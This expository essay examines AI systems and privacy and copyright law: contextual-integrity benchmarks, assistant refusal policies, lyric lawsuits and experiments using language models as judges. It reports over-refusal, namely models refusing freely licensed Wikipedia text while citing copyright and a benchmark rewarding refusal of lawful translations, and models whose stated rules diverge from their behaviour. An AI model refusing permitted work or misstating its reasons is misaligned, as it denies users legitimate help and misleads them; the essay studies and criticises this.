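The Russmedia advertisement was unlawful because the person who published it did not have permission from the person it was about. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's general theory of privacy, contextual integrity, builds on this kind of observation. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality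 or a particular purpose).

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, fits this scheme well. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's heart scan to Dr Novak, a cardiologist, and the patient has signed nothing. In one version, Dr Novak is treating the patient, and in the other, a life insurer has hired Dr Novak to assess the patient's application for a policy.

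| Parameter | Treatment | Life insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The hospital | The hospital |
| Recipient | Dr Novak | Dr Novak |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Heart scan | Heart scan |
| Transmission principle | For treatment, without written authorisation | For an insurance assessment, without written authorisation |
| Answer under HIPAA | Permitted | Prohibited |

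Only the purpose has changed. If the patient signed a valid authorisation for the insurer, HIPAA would permit the disclosure again. If a neighbour who had seen the scan told Dr Novak about it, HIPAA would not apply, because it mainly binds healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them.

Privacy Filter would mask the same words in both versions of the hospital's letter. Even a model that interpreted the letter without error would do no better if the letter didn't mention the insurer. The same problem arises when someone asks a chatbot about a named person without saying why.

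Contextual integrity was not designed to test whether a use of data is legal. A data broker may lawfully sell information against the norms people expect, and people may happily share information even where a statute forbids it. Researchers who want definite answers usually take the norms from a law, so judging whether a use fits its context becomes the same as judging whether that law permits it.

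### From logical rules to language models

Computer scientists first tried to write such norms as logic. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces this work back to languages for controlling access to records, including one from 2004 that its designers applied to electronic health records. In 2006 Barth, Nissenbaum and two colleagues turned contextual integrity into formal logic and showed that their logic could express parts of HIPAA.

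A rule in this style might permit a disclosure if the sender and the recipient are both healthcare providers, the information is a patient's medical record, and the purpose is treatment. A program can apply that rule instantly and identify which condition failed. HIPAA suits the method because it lists many permitted disclosures one by one. Li and colleagues use a breakdown of the law that contains 230 norms that permit an action and 31 that prohibit one.

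The method has more trouble with legitimate interests, the GDPR lawful basis that requires weighing a company's interests against a person's. A logical rule for it would need a condition such as "the person's interests do not override the company's", which only restates the question. Logic also can't establish the facts. Someone has to decide who counts as a healthcare provider. Dr Novak clearly does, but it is less clear whether a fitness coach who gives dietary advice does, which is an example of Hart's open texture.

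Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, give a compact version of the logic. A flow complies with a context's norms if, for each transfer in it, at least one transmission principle holds:

F ⊢ C ⟺ ∀(s, s_d, r, i) ∈ F, ∃p ∈ P : p(s, s_d, r, i) = true

Here F is the flow, C the context, s the subject, s_d the sender, r the recipient, i the type of information and P the set of transmission principles. Read literally, the formula allows a disclosure if any one permission applies, even if a prohibition also applies. Encoding HIPAA would require writing each prohibition into the permissions as an exception, or checking the prohibitions separately.

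Language models offered a way to translate ordinary descriptions into legal terms. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the parameters from laws and cases, and built hierarchies of 8,993 roles and 7,875 types of information. Software can use the hierarchies to work out, for example, that a cardiologist is a doctor and therefore a healthcare provider. They also used the material to test how well language models judge legality.

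### Who set the answers in PrivaCI-Bench

PrivaCI-Bench contains about 6,400 descriptions of events. A model reads each one and answers whether a particular law permits it, prohibits it or does not apply. The answers came from different places for each law:

- *HIPAA:* court cases that an earlier project, GoldCoin, had collected.
- *GDPR, prohibited:* real European cases from online databases and trackers of enforcement decisions.
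- *GDPR, permitted:* companies' own privacy policies, along with artificial examples.
- *EU AI Act:* an online compliance questionnaire. The team went through combinations of answers, took the questionnaire's verdict for each, and had GPT-4o write a story to match.
- *Other US laws:* cases on privacy and technology listed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The team tested six models, the largest being DeepSeek R1. They prompted the models with a plain question, with instructions to reason step by step, and in some cases with extracts from the law that software had retrieved. The table compares the best result for each law with the accuracy of a program that ignores the description and always gives the most common answer.

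| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Always the commonest answer | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | 50% | 89% (DeepSeek R1) |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | none | 78% | 92% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| EU AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | 34% | 78% (QwQ-32B) |
| Other US laws | 11 | 58 | none | 84% | 72% (Mistral-7B) |

On the ACLU cases, no model did as well as a program that always answered "prohibited". DeepSeek R1's 89% accuracy on the HIPAA cases is much higher, but only 19 of those 211 cases are violations. A model could miss every violation and still score 91%, so the 89% is weak evidence that DeepSeek R1 can recognise an unlawful disclosure.

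The GDPR score of 92% has a different weakness. The permitted examples come largely from privacy policies and the prohibited ones from enforcement cases, which describe misconduct. A model could get most of them right by recognising the style, without knowing any law. The "permitted" labels are also legally doubtful. No judge approved these policies, and one of the two collections they came from dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect. Li and colleagues removed policies from that collection if they had no link to a GDPR provision, but a policy can be linked to a provision without complying with it.

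Some of the low scores are hard to interpret too. Asking DeepSeek R1 to reason step by step cut its GDPR accuracy from 91% to 48%. The team limited answers to 512 tokens and marked an answer wrong if its software couldn't read it, so part of the drop may come from answers that were cut off before they reached a conclusion.

The models did better when the researchers supplied the correct parameters and the relevant legal provisions. This supports the idea that contextual integrity helps, but the parameters included the purpose and whether the person had consented. In the heart scan example, that information would have given a model the one fact that decides the case. The descriptions may give models a similar advantage, since someone summarising a decided case tends to include the facts that decided it. A hospital's software would have to find those facts among thousands of messages, and they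 might not be recorded at all.

Three of the researchers checked a sample of 30 cases for each of HIPAA, the GDPR and the AI Act, and agreed with at least 96% of the answers in each sample. Samples that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%. The check also tested only whether the researchers agreed with the recorded answers, not whether independent lawyers would.

### Training a model on those answers

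Hu and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, used the benchmark to both train and test a model. They started with OpenThinker-7B, a small model trained to reason about science and mathematics. They collected worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, kept those that passed checks on relevance and the final answer, and trained the small model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the benchmark's label and 0 otherwise. They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing.

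| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B, before this training | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% |
| The same model, after training | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.7% | 87.7% | 81.2% |

A small model that a hospital could run on its own computers therefore matched a model nearly a hundred times its size on this test. Some of the gains are weaker evidence than others, though. The HIPAA test used only a fifth of the cases, about 43, so the improvement from 81.4% to 88.4% amounts to three more correct answers. The largest gain was on the AI Act, where all the answers came from a questionnaire and GPT-4o wrote all the stories, so the model may have partly learned how that questionnaire works.

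A model can also earn the reward through a lucky shortcut instead of good legal reasoning. If sounding like a privacy policy predicts "permitted" in the training cases, a model that relies on that pattern earns the full reward, and also earns points on test cases from the same sources. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that the model learned more than this, because its score rose from 63.5% to 72.5% on LegalBench, a separate collection of legal reasoning tasks. A general improvement in legal reasoning is therefore plausible, but LegalBench does not test questions such as whether a hospital may send a scan to an insurer.

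These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones would very probably score higher. But a higher score on the same cases would not show what the models had learned. Pairs of cases like the two versions of the heart scan would be more informative. Lawyers could change one fact in a decided case so that the answer flips, and give a model credit only if it got both versions right. A program that always answered "prohibited" or judged by writing style would score zero. The lawyers could also delete the decisive fact and check whether the model's output includes a request for that fact. PrivaCI-Bench has no category for such a response.

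## AI assistants asked for copyrighted text or personal information

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can ask the user for a missing fact before answering, while the models tested on PrivaCI-Bench had to answer from the description they were given. But an assistant is in a worse position than a platform or search engine, which decides what to do about material somebody else has published and can restore or remove it later. An assistant produces the text itself, usually within seconds, and nobody can take it back once the user has read it.

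### Three places to block an answer

Developers can train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They show it many requests with the responses they want, or reward those responses, until it tends to refuse similar requests. The model then generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, so an auditor has no separate score or threshold to inspect.

Companies can also run a separate classifier on the request, the draft answer or both. OpenAI offers developers one, the moderation endpoint. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes it as flagging sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, none of which covers copyright. To check for personal information, a company could use a detector like Privacy Filter.

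The remaining option is to compare the output with known text, as Content ID does with video. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, has a filter that checks a suggestion and some of the code around it for matches in the public code on GitHub. GitHub's documentation has given the length of the comparison as about 150 characters, or roughly four lines. Users can have Copilot hide matching suggestions, or show them with links to the matching projects and their licences.

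The figure is close to the 160 characters of text that German law treats as a minor use, and it has similar weaknesses. Many programmers publish code under licences that let anyone reuse it if they keep the copyright notice, so a match may be lawful. Standard code that thousands of projects share will also match. A copied function may not match if every variable has been renamed, although renaming variables is a poor defence to a copyright claim. Showing the programmer the licence is more useful than hiding the suggestion, because the licence helps determine whether using the code is lawful.

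Matching also requires a collection of texts to compare against. GitHub hosts the public code it searches, but a company that wanted to filter lyrics or novels would need copies of them, along with their dates. Without the dates, its filter would block both a Keats poem, which is out of copyright, and a song released last month.

### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version puts its copyright and privacy sections at "root" level, so neither users nor developers who build products on the models can override those instructions. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to either section.

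The copyright section is one sentence long, followed by two examples. The assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. In the examples, it declines to give the lyrics of a song that is still in copyright, offering to analyse the themes instead, and declines to get round a newspaper's paywall. The privacy section forbids answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online, and adds that what counts as private "depends in part on context". The two sections mix standards with instructions that are close to rules:

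| Instruction | What the model has to establish | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Respect creators' rights | What respect requires in this case | A standard |
| Don't give the lyrics of a song in copyright | Whether the copyright has expired | A rule |
| Don't give private information | Whether it is private in this context | A standard |
| Don't give an official's personal phone number | Whether the number is personal | A rule |
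| Work on text that the user has supplied | Whether the user supplied it | A rule |

OpenAI's guidance has a separate section on translating, summarising or reformatting material that a user provides. In one example, the assistant should turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to provide what they upload, since its terms forbid them to violate other people's rights. It adds that the model will often lack the context to decide whether somebody is misusing the service.

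*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post about the 2024 version, objects that the two copyright examples are very different. Its writer found the complete lyrics of "Ghostbusters" on the open web in five seconds, whereas a paywalled article is not freely available. Refusing to supply the lyrics therefore keeps them from almost nobody. That is a fair point about the practical effect, but a lyrics site may have a licence from the publishers, and an assistant that gave the same text without one could reduce the income from licensed lyrics.

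Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on standards. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers dangers such as biological weapons, but not copyright or privacy, which are left for the model to weigh. The document recognises that brief quotation, analysis and parody can be legitimate. It also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. This is sensible when the sender is unknown, and a classifier does the same thing, because it treats everyone who sends identical words alike.

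Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because a model can learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons. Asking a model about its policy is not a reliable check either. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) had four models state their own rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, then compared those rules with the models' responses. The consistency scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.80, where 1 means a model always did what it said it would. The requests were about harm in general, so the scores can't be applied to copyright, but a user who asks an assistant how much of a poem it will quote has reason not to put much trust in the answer.

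### Four requests

When a user asks for the full lyrics of a song released this year, refusing is nearly always right, because the song is certainly in copyright and the user wants all of it. Refusing can be wrong if the user wrote the song or the company has a licence from the publisher. The company can tell the model about a licence, but the model has no way to confirm that the user wrote the song.

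Another user asks for a poem in the public domain. If it is an ode by Keats, who died in 1821, anybody may copy it and a refusal is a mistake. Walter de la Mare's "The Listeners" is harder. It appeared in 1912, so its American copyright has expired, but de la Mare died in 1956, so British and EU copyright lasts until the end of 2026. The correct answer for a user in London changes on 1 January 2027. An assistant can calculate the answer from the publication date, the poet's date of death, the user's country and today's date. It also has to check for modern translations of old poems, because the translator has a copyright too.

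The third user is reviewing a recent novel and wants the paragraph in which the narrator confesses. Quotation for review is a standard example of fair use, and one paragraph is a tiny part of a novel. But anyone can claim to be a reviewer. A 90,000-word novel with 150-word paragraphs has 600 paragraphs, so a user could obtain the whole book in 600 requests, each harmless alone, by hand or with a short program. A company could limit this with software outside the model that counts how much of each book an account has received.

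It is also unclear whose purpose matters. The reviewer wants to criticise the book, but the company that supplies the paragraph is selling a service. In 1996 an American appeals court held that a commercial copy shop could not rely on its student customers' educational purpose when it sold them photocopied course materials. A publisher could make the same argument about an assistant. If the reviewer types the paragraph in herself and asks for help with her commentary, she avoids most of this difficulty, as well as the risk that the model will misquote the book.

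The fourth user asks for a named woman's home address. He may be stalking her, or he may be a process server, who delivers court papers to people being sued, and the request would be worded the same way in either case. OpenAI treats home addresses as information to withhold. In one example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the home addresses of a company's staff, and the assistant refuses but suggests other ways to make contact.

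Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for someone's home address and ten of them mean harm. Refusing everyone may be the right policy even though it gives the wrong answer to 990 of them, an error rate of 99%. A process server who is wrongly refused can pay for a database that checks its customers, or ask the court to allow another method of delivery, so the refusal delays him and costs him some money. If a stalker gets the address, the woman he is looking for may have to move house, or worse. Even if the address is already online, an assistant that can search the web saves him the work of finding it and combining it with her workplace and daily routine. In *Google Spain*, the CJEU had a similar concern about the profile that a search for a person's name can produce.

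### Refusing text that anyone may copy

Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, repeating the requests every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution. The models still refused to reproduce some pages, and the GPT models sometimes gave copyright as a reason. One response cited the text's "length and copyright policies".

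Such mistakes were rare. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages in September 2025 and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, for all reasons combined. The paper gives no separate rate for copyright, but for GPT-5 it can't have been higher than 1.2%, or about 37 pages. These figures include only open refusals and leave out responses in which a model silently shortened or altered the text, which a user might not notice.

The stated reasons for GPT-4.1's refusals may not be the real ones. Length was a stated reason for 69.8% of them, yet the model repeated a page longer than one it had refused partly for its length more than 380 times. It also refused 173 pages on some dates and repeated them on others. When the researchers sent one page about abortion politics 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times. A refusal that mentions copyright therefore isn't good evidence that the model identified a copyright problem, and asking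 again sometimes gets a different result.

### Counting a single sentence as infringement

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, looked for the opposite mistake. They showed 12 models images of copyrighted text from books, news articles, song lyrics and software manuals, and asked the models to repeat it, extract one sentence, paraphrase it or translate it. Some versions included a copyright notice in the image or the accompanying text. The table gives the share of requests that four commercial models refused.

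| Model | Repeat | Extract a sentence | Paraphrase | Translate | Average, no notice | Average, detailed notice in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are now useful mainly for showing what the study counted. Xu and colleagues conclude that 11 of the 12 models struggle to respect copyright, with GPT-4o the exception. But they treat every request as a potential infringement, even one for the first sentence of a page. Quoting one sentence of a novel in a review is among the safest kinds of fair use. Someone who photographs a foreign-language news article and asks for a translation to read at home also has a reasonable case. GPT-4o's 95% refusal rate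 for translation earns it a good score in the study, but a lawyer might regard many of those refusals as errors. The refusals would also conflict with the October 2025 *Model Spec*, under which the assistant should translate text that a user supplies.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not apply a strict legal test of infringement, since copyright law differs between countries. That is defensible in a study of general caution, but it means that a developer who trained a model to do well on this benchmark would be training it to refuse requests from reviewers.

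Copyright notices are also a weak proxy for copyright status. A work can be in copyright without one, so a model that treated every work without a notice as free to reproduce would often be wrong. A notice may also cover only part of a book, such as the introduction and footnotes in a new edition of Keats.

Xu and colleagues also built a checker, CopyGuard, that works alongside a model. It scans the text in the image for words such as "All Rights Reserved". If it finds none, it searches the web for the source and has a language model look up the copyright status. Meanwhile, another step assesses the request. If the work is in copyright and the request looks risky, CopyGuard warns the model and suggests a safer one, such as a summary. With CopyGuard, Claude 3.7 refused every request to repeat the text, up from 22%, and 85% of requests to translate it, up from 3%.

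Looking up a text's copyright status is better than guessing it from the text, because the lookup supplies a fact the request doesn't contain. The evidence that CopyGuard causes no wrongful refusals is weaker. It refused none of 80 requests about uncopyrighted text and none of 80 requests for things like summaries, but a checker that wrongly refused 3% of such requests would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes in 80. More importantly, the instructions for assessing requests list paraphrasing and translation as examples of likely infringement, so refusing a lawful translation would count as a success.

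### Lyrics in a Munich court

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held OpenAI responsible for copyrighted song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, rather than the users who requested them. GEMA, the German music licensing society, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Simple requests were enough to make the chatbot reproduce much of the lyrics. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

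The court also held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, because they had memorised the songs in a form that people could retrieve. It held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover these copies. If higher courts agree, a company whose output filter blocked every request for "Männer" could still be liable for the copy inside the model. To avoid liability, it would have to prevent memorisation during training or obtain a licence.

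The part of the case about outputs was easy. A filter that compared answers with the nine songs could have stopped the long verbatim passages without judging whether an exception applied, since a bare request for lyrics involves no review or parody. Using such a filter would have required a copy of the lyrics and an operator with a reason to install it.

### The guardrails in *Concord v. Anthropic*

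American music publishers, including Concord and Universal, sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics, sometimes even when users had asked for a new song. The two sides reached a partial agreement, which a federal judge in California approved in January 2025. Without admitting infringement, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers report that the guardrails are failing, Anthropic has to investigate and respond.

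The agreement covered only what Claude produces. In March 2025 the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the lawsuit continued, so training remained in dispute.

The arrangement reduces leaks but not mistaken refusals. The publishers know their own songs, can test Claude whenever they like, and have a right to a reply when they find a leak. Someone refused a folk song from 1850 has no such right and probably assumes the refusal was correct. Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive at least gives users a complaint procedure when a platform blocks a lawful upload. A comparable step for assistants would be for the company to test its guardrails on public-domain lyrics and short quotations and publish how many they block.

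### Facts a court would have

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model that applies written principles to a new prompt with a judge who applies statutes and precedents to a new case. Both have to extend general language to situations its writers did not foresee. The comparison is useful for interpreting rules but weaker for establishing facts. A judge hears from both sides, sees documents and can compel testimony, while the assistant hears from only one side. The novelist or the woman whose address is requested doesn't know the conversation is happening. OpenAI writes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", including the user's intent and what will happen to the answer.

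An assistant can ask the user for facts it lacks, and for some facts this works well. A user who wants "The Listeners" has little reason to lie about which country he is in, and the company may be able to check this roughly from his connection. A user who wants a poem translated can say whether she has the text. In these cases, an assistant that asks one question will do better than a classifier that must choose between "allow" and "refuse" on the first message.

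Questions about purpose are different, because the people the rule is meant to stop can work out which answer will work. If the assistant gave the home address to everyone who claimed to be a process server, the honest users among the 1,000 would get it, and so would any of the ten dangerous users willing to lie. OpenAI's instructions on illicit requests tell the model never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Where the intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, they tell it to assume the best and help. The privacy section includes a question about purpose, but only after a refusal. The assistant won't give out the mayor of Toronto's personal number, but it invites the user to explain why he wants to reach her so that it can suggest an official channel.

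Other systems make declarations useful by attaching consequences to them. Americans send counter-notices under penalty of perjury, and German users who repeatedly flag uploads falsely lose the option for a time. An assistant could borrow part of this for quotations. It could accept a user's statement that she is writing a review, supply the paragraph, count how many it supplies from each book, and withdraw the option from accounts that are evidently copying the whole book. The few paragraphs wrongly released before then would do little damage. Counting doesn't help with a home address, because the first wrong answer does all the harm. Somebody able to verify the process server's identity has to do so before the assistant discloses the address.

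## Experiments with language models as judges

A judge usually has evidence from both sides, which an AI assistant lacks. Researchers have tested how language models decide legal disputes when they receive the same file as a judge. The results are the strongest challenge to scepticism about automated legal judgment, because these models can process the facts and both sides' arguments, apply a test with several factors, and produce written reasons, rather than relying on a crude proxy such as the length of a clip.

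### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal was based on a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of helping an allied army commit war crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

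Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that supported affirming the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or a man who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, although not binding, while the defendant's character was arguably legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction.

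| | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports affirming | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversing | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant. They also affirmed more often when the precedent weighed against affirming, which may be chance in such a small group. GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character. Legal scholars call this formalism, or deciding by the legal materials alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to things like fairness, policy and sympathy.

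The label overstates how closely GPT-4o followed precedent. When the precedent supported reversal, it still affirmed 76% of the time, and Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming. It also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, too many for GPT-4o to process at once. Newer models accept much longer documents, so that limitation, at least, is out of date.

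Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges, it often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work in its opinions but dismissed that work as irrelevant.

### A car accident in two states

The second study used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

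Half of the versions placed the court in Wyoming, where a rule tells courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half placed it in South Dakota, where a standard tells courts to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Courts there consider where the injury and the careless driving occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. Klerman and Spamann took the precedents to mean that the law of the state where both parties lived should apply. They also swapped the state where the accident happened with the state where the parties lived, and made either the driver or the victim more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

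In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials and ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52% of the time.

| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Expected law | Judges who applied it, sympathetic victim | Judges who applied it, sympathetic driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, with cap | 33% | 100% |
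| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, with cap | 18% | 33% |

If each version counts equally, the judges reached the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. That fits the usual view that rules constrain judges more than standards do. But the 61 judges were spread over eight versions, so some versions had only a few judges, and Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" for that view.

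The judges also worked without clerks or colleagues and had far less time than in a real case, so the experiment probably makes them look worse than they are in court.

### What the judges may have been doing

Some of the departures were probably mistakes, most often about where the victim lived at the time of the accident. A judge who misreads an address is wrong, and a model that doesn't make that mistake is better at the job.

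Other departures look deliberate. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the expected answer for 46% of them included it. The file described the victim's injuries in gruesome detail, and judges may have thought it unjust to cut her compensation by two-thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including the Kansas Supreme Court in 2019, after the experiment. The gap between expected and actual use of the cap was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which suggests that judges more readily avoid a result they dislike when the law's wording leaves them discretion.

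Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary also titled *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, add that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard often applied the law of the place of the accident, as the Wyoming rule would have required. When the accident happened in Nebraska, this habit and a dislike of the cap both led to Nebraska law, which would explain why so few judges reached the expected answer in the last row of the table.

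Posner and Saran also doubt that all of these answers were errors. The South Dakota standard lists several connections to weigh, and the precedents don't clearly make the parties' home decisive. One judge applied Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the victim's treatment all took place there, and called the argument from the parties' shared home "trivial". A lawyer could disagree with that opinion and still accept that it was based on law.

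GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore means that it always gave the most weight to the factor the experimenters had in mind. They scored only one answer as correct, which in effect turned the standard into a rule. This affects half of the 200 runs. The score under the Wyoming rule is more reliable because the place of the accident determines the correct answer.

### Whether departures are a virtue

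Posner and Saran suggest that judges may sometimes serve the law by departing from its formal terms. A judge who refuses to apply a harsh cap corrects an injustice in one case, and enough such refusals may lead a court or legislature to change the law. On this view, a model that never departs from those terms could endanger the rule of law, because the law would lose one of the ways it adapts.

The argument works better for the cap than for the war-crimes case, where judges seem to have favoured a man because he was likeable. Even with the cap, though, a driver who owes an extra $500,000 because a judge privately disliked it can't easily appeal against a reason the opinion leaves out. Few of the opinions discussed the cap's effect on the victim. The Kansas Supreme Court, by contrast, published its reasons when it struck down the cap.

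Telling a model to decide by justice instead of law doesn't make it decide as judges do. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the law against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

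Fair use requires both following the law and doing justice. The four factors are law, but weighing a critic's interest in quoting a film against the studio's interest in being paid involves judging what is fair to each. A model that treats "follow the law" and "do justice" as alternatives might apply the factors as a checklist. Nobody has shown that it would, and the three models Katz and Zamir tested are no longer the newest.

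### How results differ between models

Posner and Saran repeated the car accident experiment with other models.

| Decision-maker | Expected answer | Did better under |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | Neither |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | Neither |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | The rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | The rule |
| o4-mini | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | The rule |
| Federal judges | 52% | The rule, on weak evidence |
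| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | The standard |

GPT-4.1 reached the expected answer in every run under the standard and in none under the rule. It apparently chose the law of the parties' home regardless of the governing law. A developer who had tested it only on the South Dakota cases would have seen a perfect score and concluded that it could apply a standard. The error showed up only because the experiment also included cases where choosing the home law was wrong.

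Further checks give the best scores some support. To test whether GPT-5 had met the material in training, Posner and Saran asked it to identify the study the file came from. It couldn't, and more than once it confidently named Cass Sunstein, a law professor who had nothing to do with the study. They also told GPT-5 it was taking part in an experiment and gave it more explicit instructions about the sympathetic party, but the results stayed the same.

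Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs are not equivalent to 200 judges. The runs are closer to asking one person the same eight questions 25 times each, and all eight questions are variations on one accident. GPT-5 also received findings of fact that an earlier judge had supposedly made, so it didn't have to decide who was telling the truth or notice that a document was missing, tasks that cause platforms a lot of trouble.

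Two models had already scored 100% on this case, and newer models very probably would too, so it can no longer measure progress. Gains on broader tests are small. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, which ranks models on the legal reasoning tasks mentioned earlier, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 87.0%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the test's own answers.

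### Changing the wording of the question

An early worry about models as judges was that they gave different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran describe a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 invented legal disputes and asked which of two parties should win. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions. In another study from that year, Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording often produced very different answers to legal questions.

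If a model gives different answers to the same question, a company can run it several times and use the most common answer, or send the split cases to a person. Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with, because a model can consistently give one answer to one version of a question and the opposite answer to another. Suppose a platform asks a model "Is this clip fair use?" about a million uploads, and 5% of the verdicts would change if it asked "Does this clip infringe copyright?" The choice between two reasonable wordings would then decide 50,000 cases, without the uploaders or studios knowing that a choice had been made.

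The models in these studies are old, and GPT-5's consistency in the car accident case suggests that newer models have solved at least part of the problem. But that case was a favourable test, because the file contained a legal comment pointing fairly directly to the parties' home. Wording is likely to matter most when the arguments are closely balanced, so a test of whether current models are stable would need to use close cases.

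In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that a firm or court that picks a model for contract questions is choosing between competing philosophies of contract. He recommends disclosing the model and the prompts, and checking high-stakes advice against several systems. If the systems disagree, someone still has to decide which one is right.

### Predicting what ordinary people would say

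Other experiments use models to predict how ordinary people understand a word or judge an action. Engel and McAdams (2024), whose work Posner and Saran summarise in the war-crimes study, asked GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards are "vehicles", using the old example of a ban on vehicles in the park. Its answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well.

This is useful evidence about Hart's unsettled cases, where it is unclear what a word covers. But a survey about the word doesn't help with Fuller's war-memorial truck, because nearly everyone would call the truck a vehicle and they may still disagree about whether the ban should apply to it.

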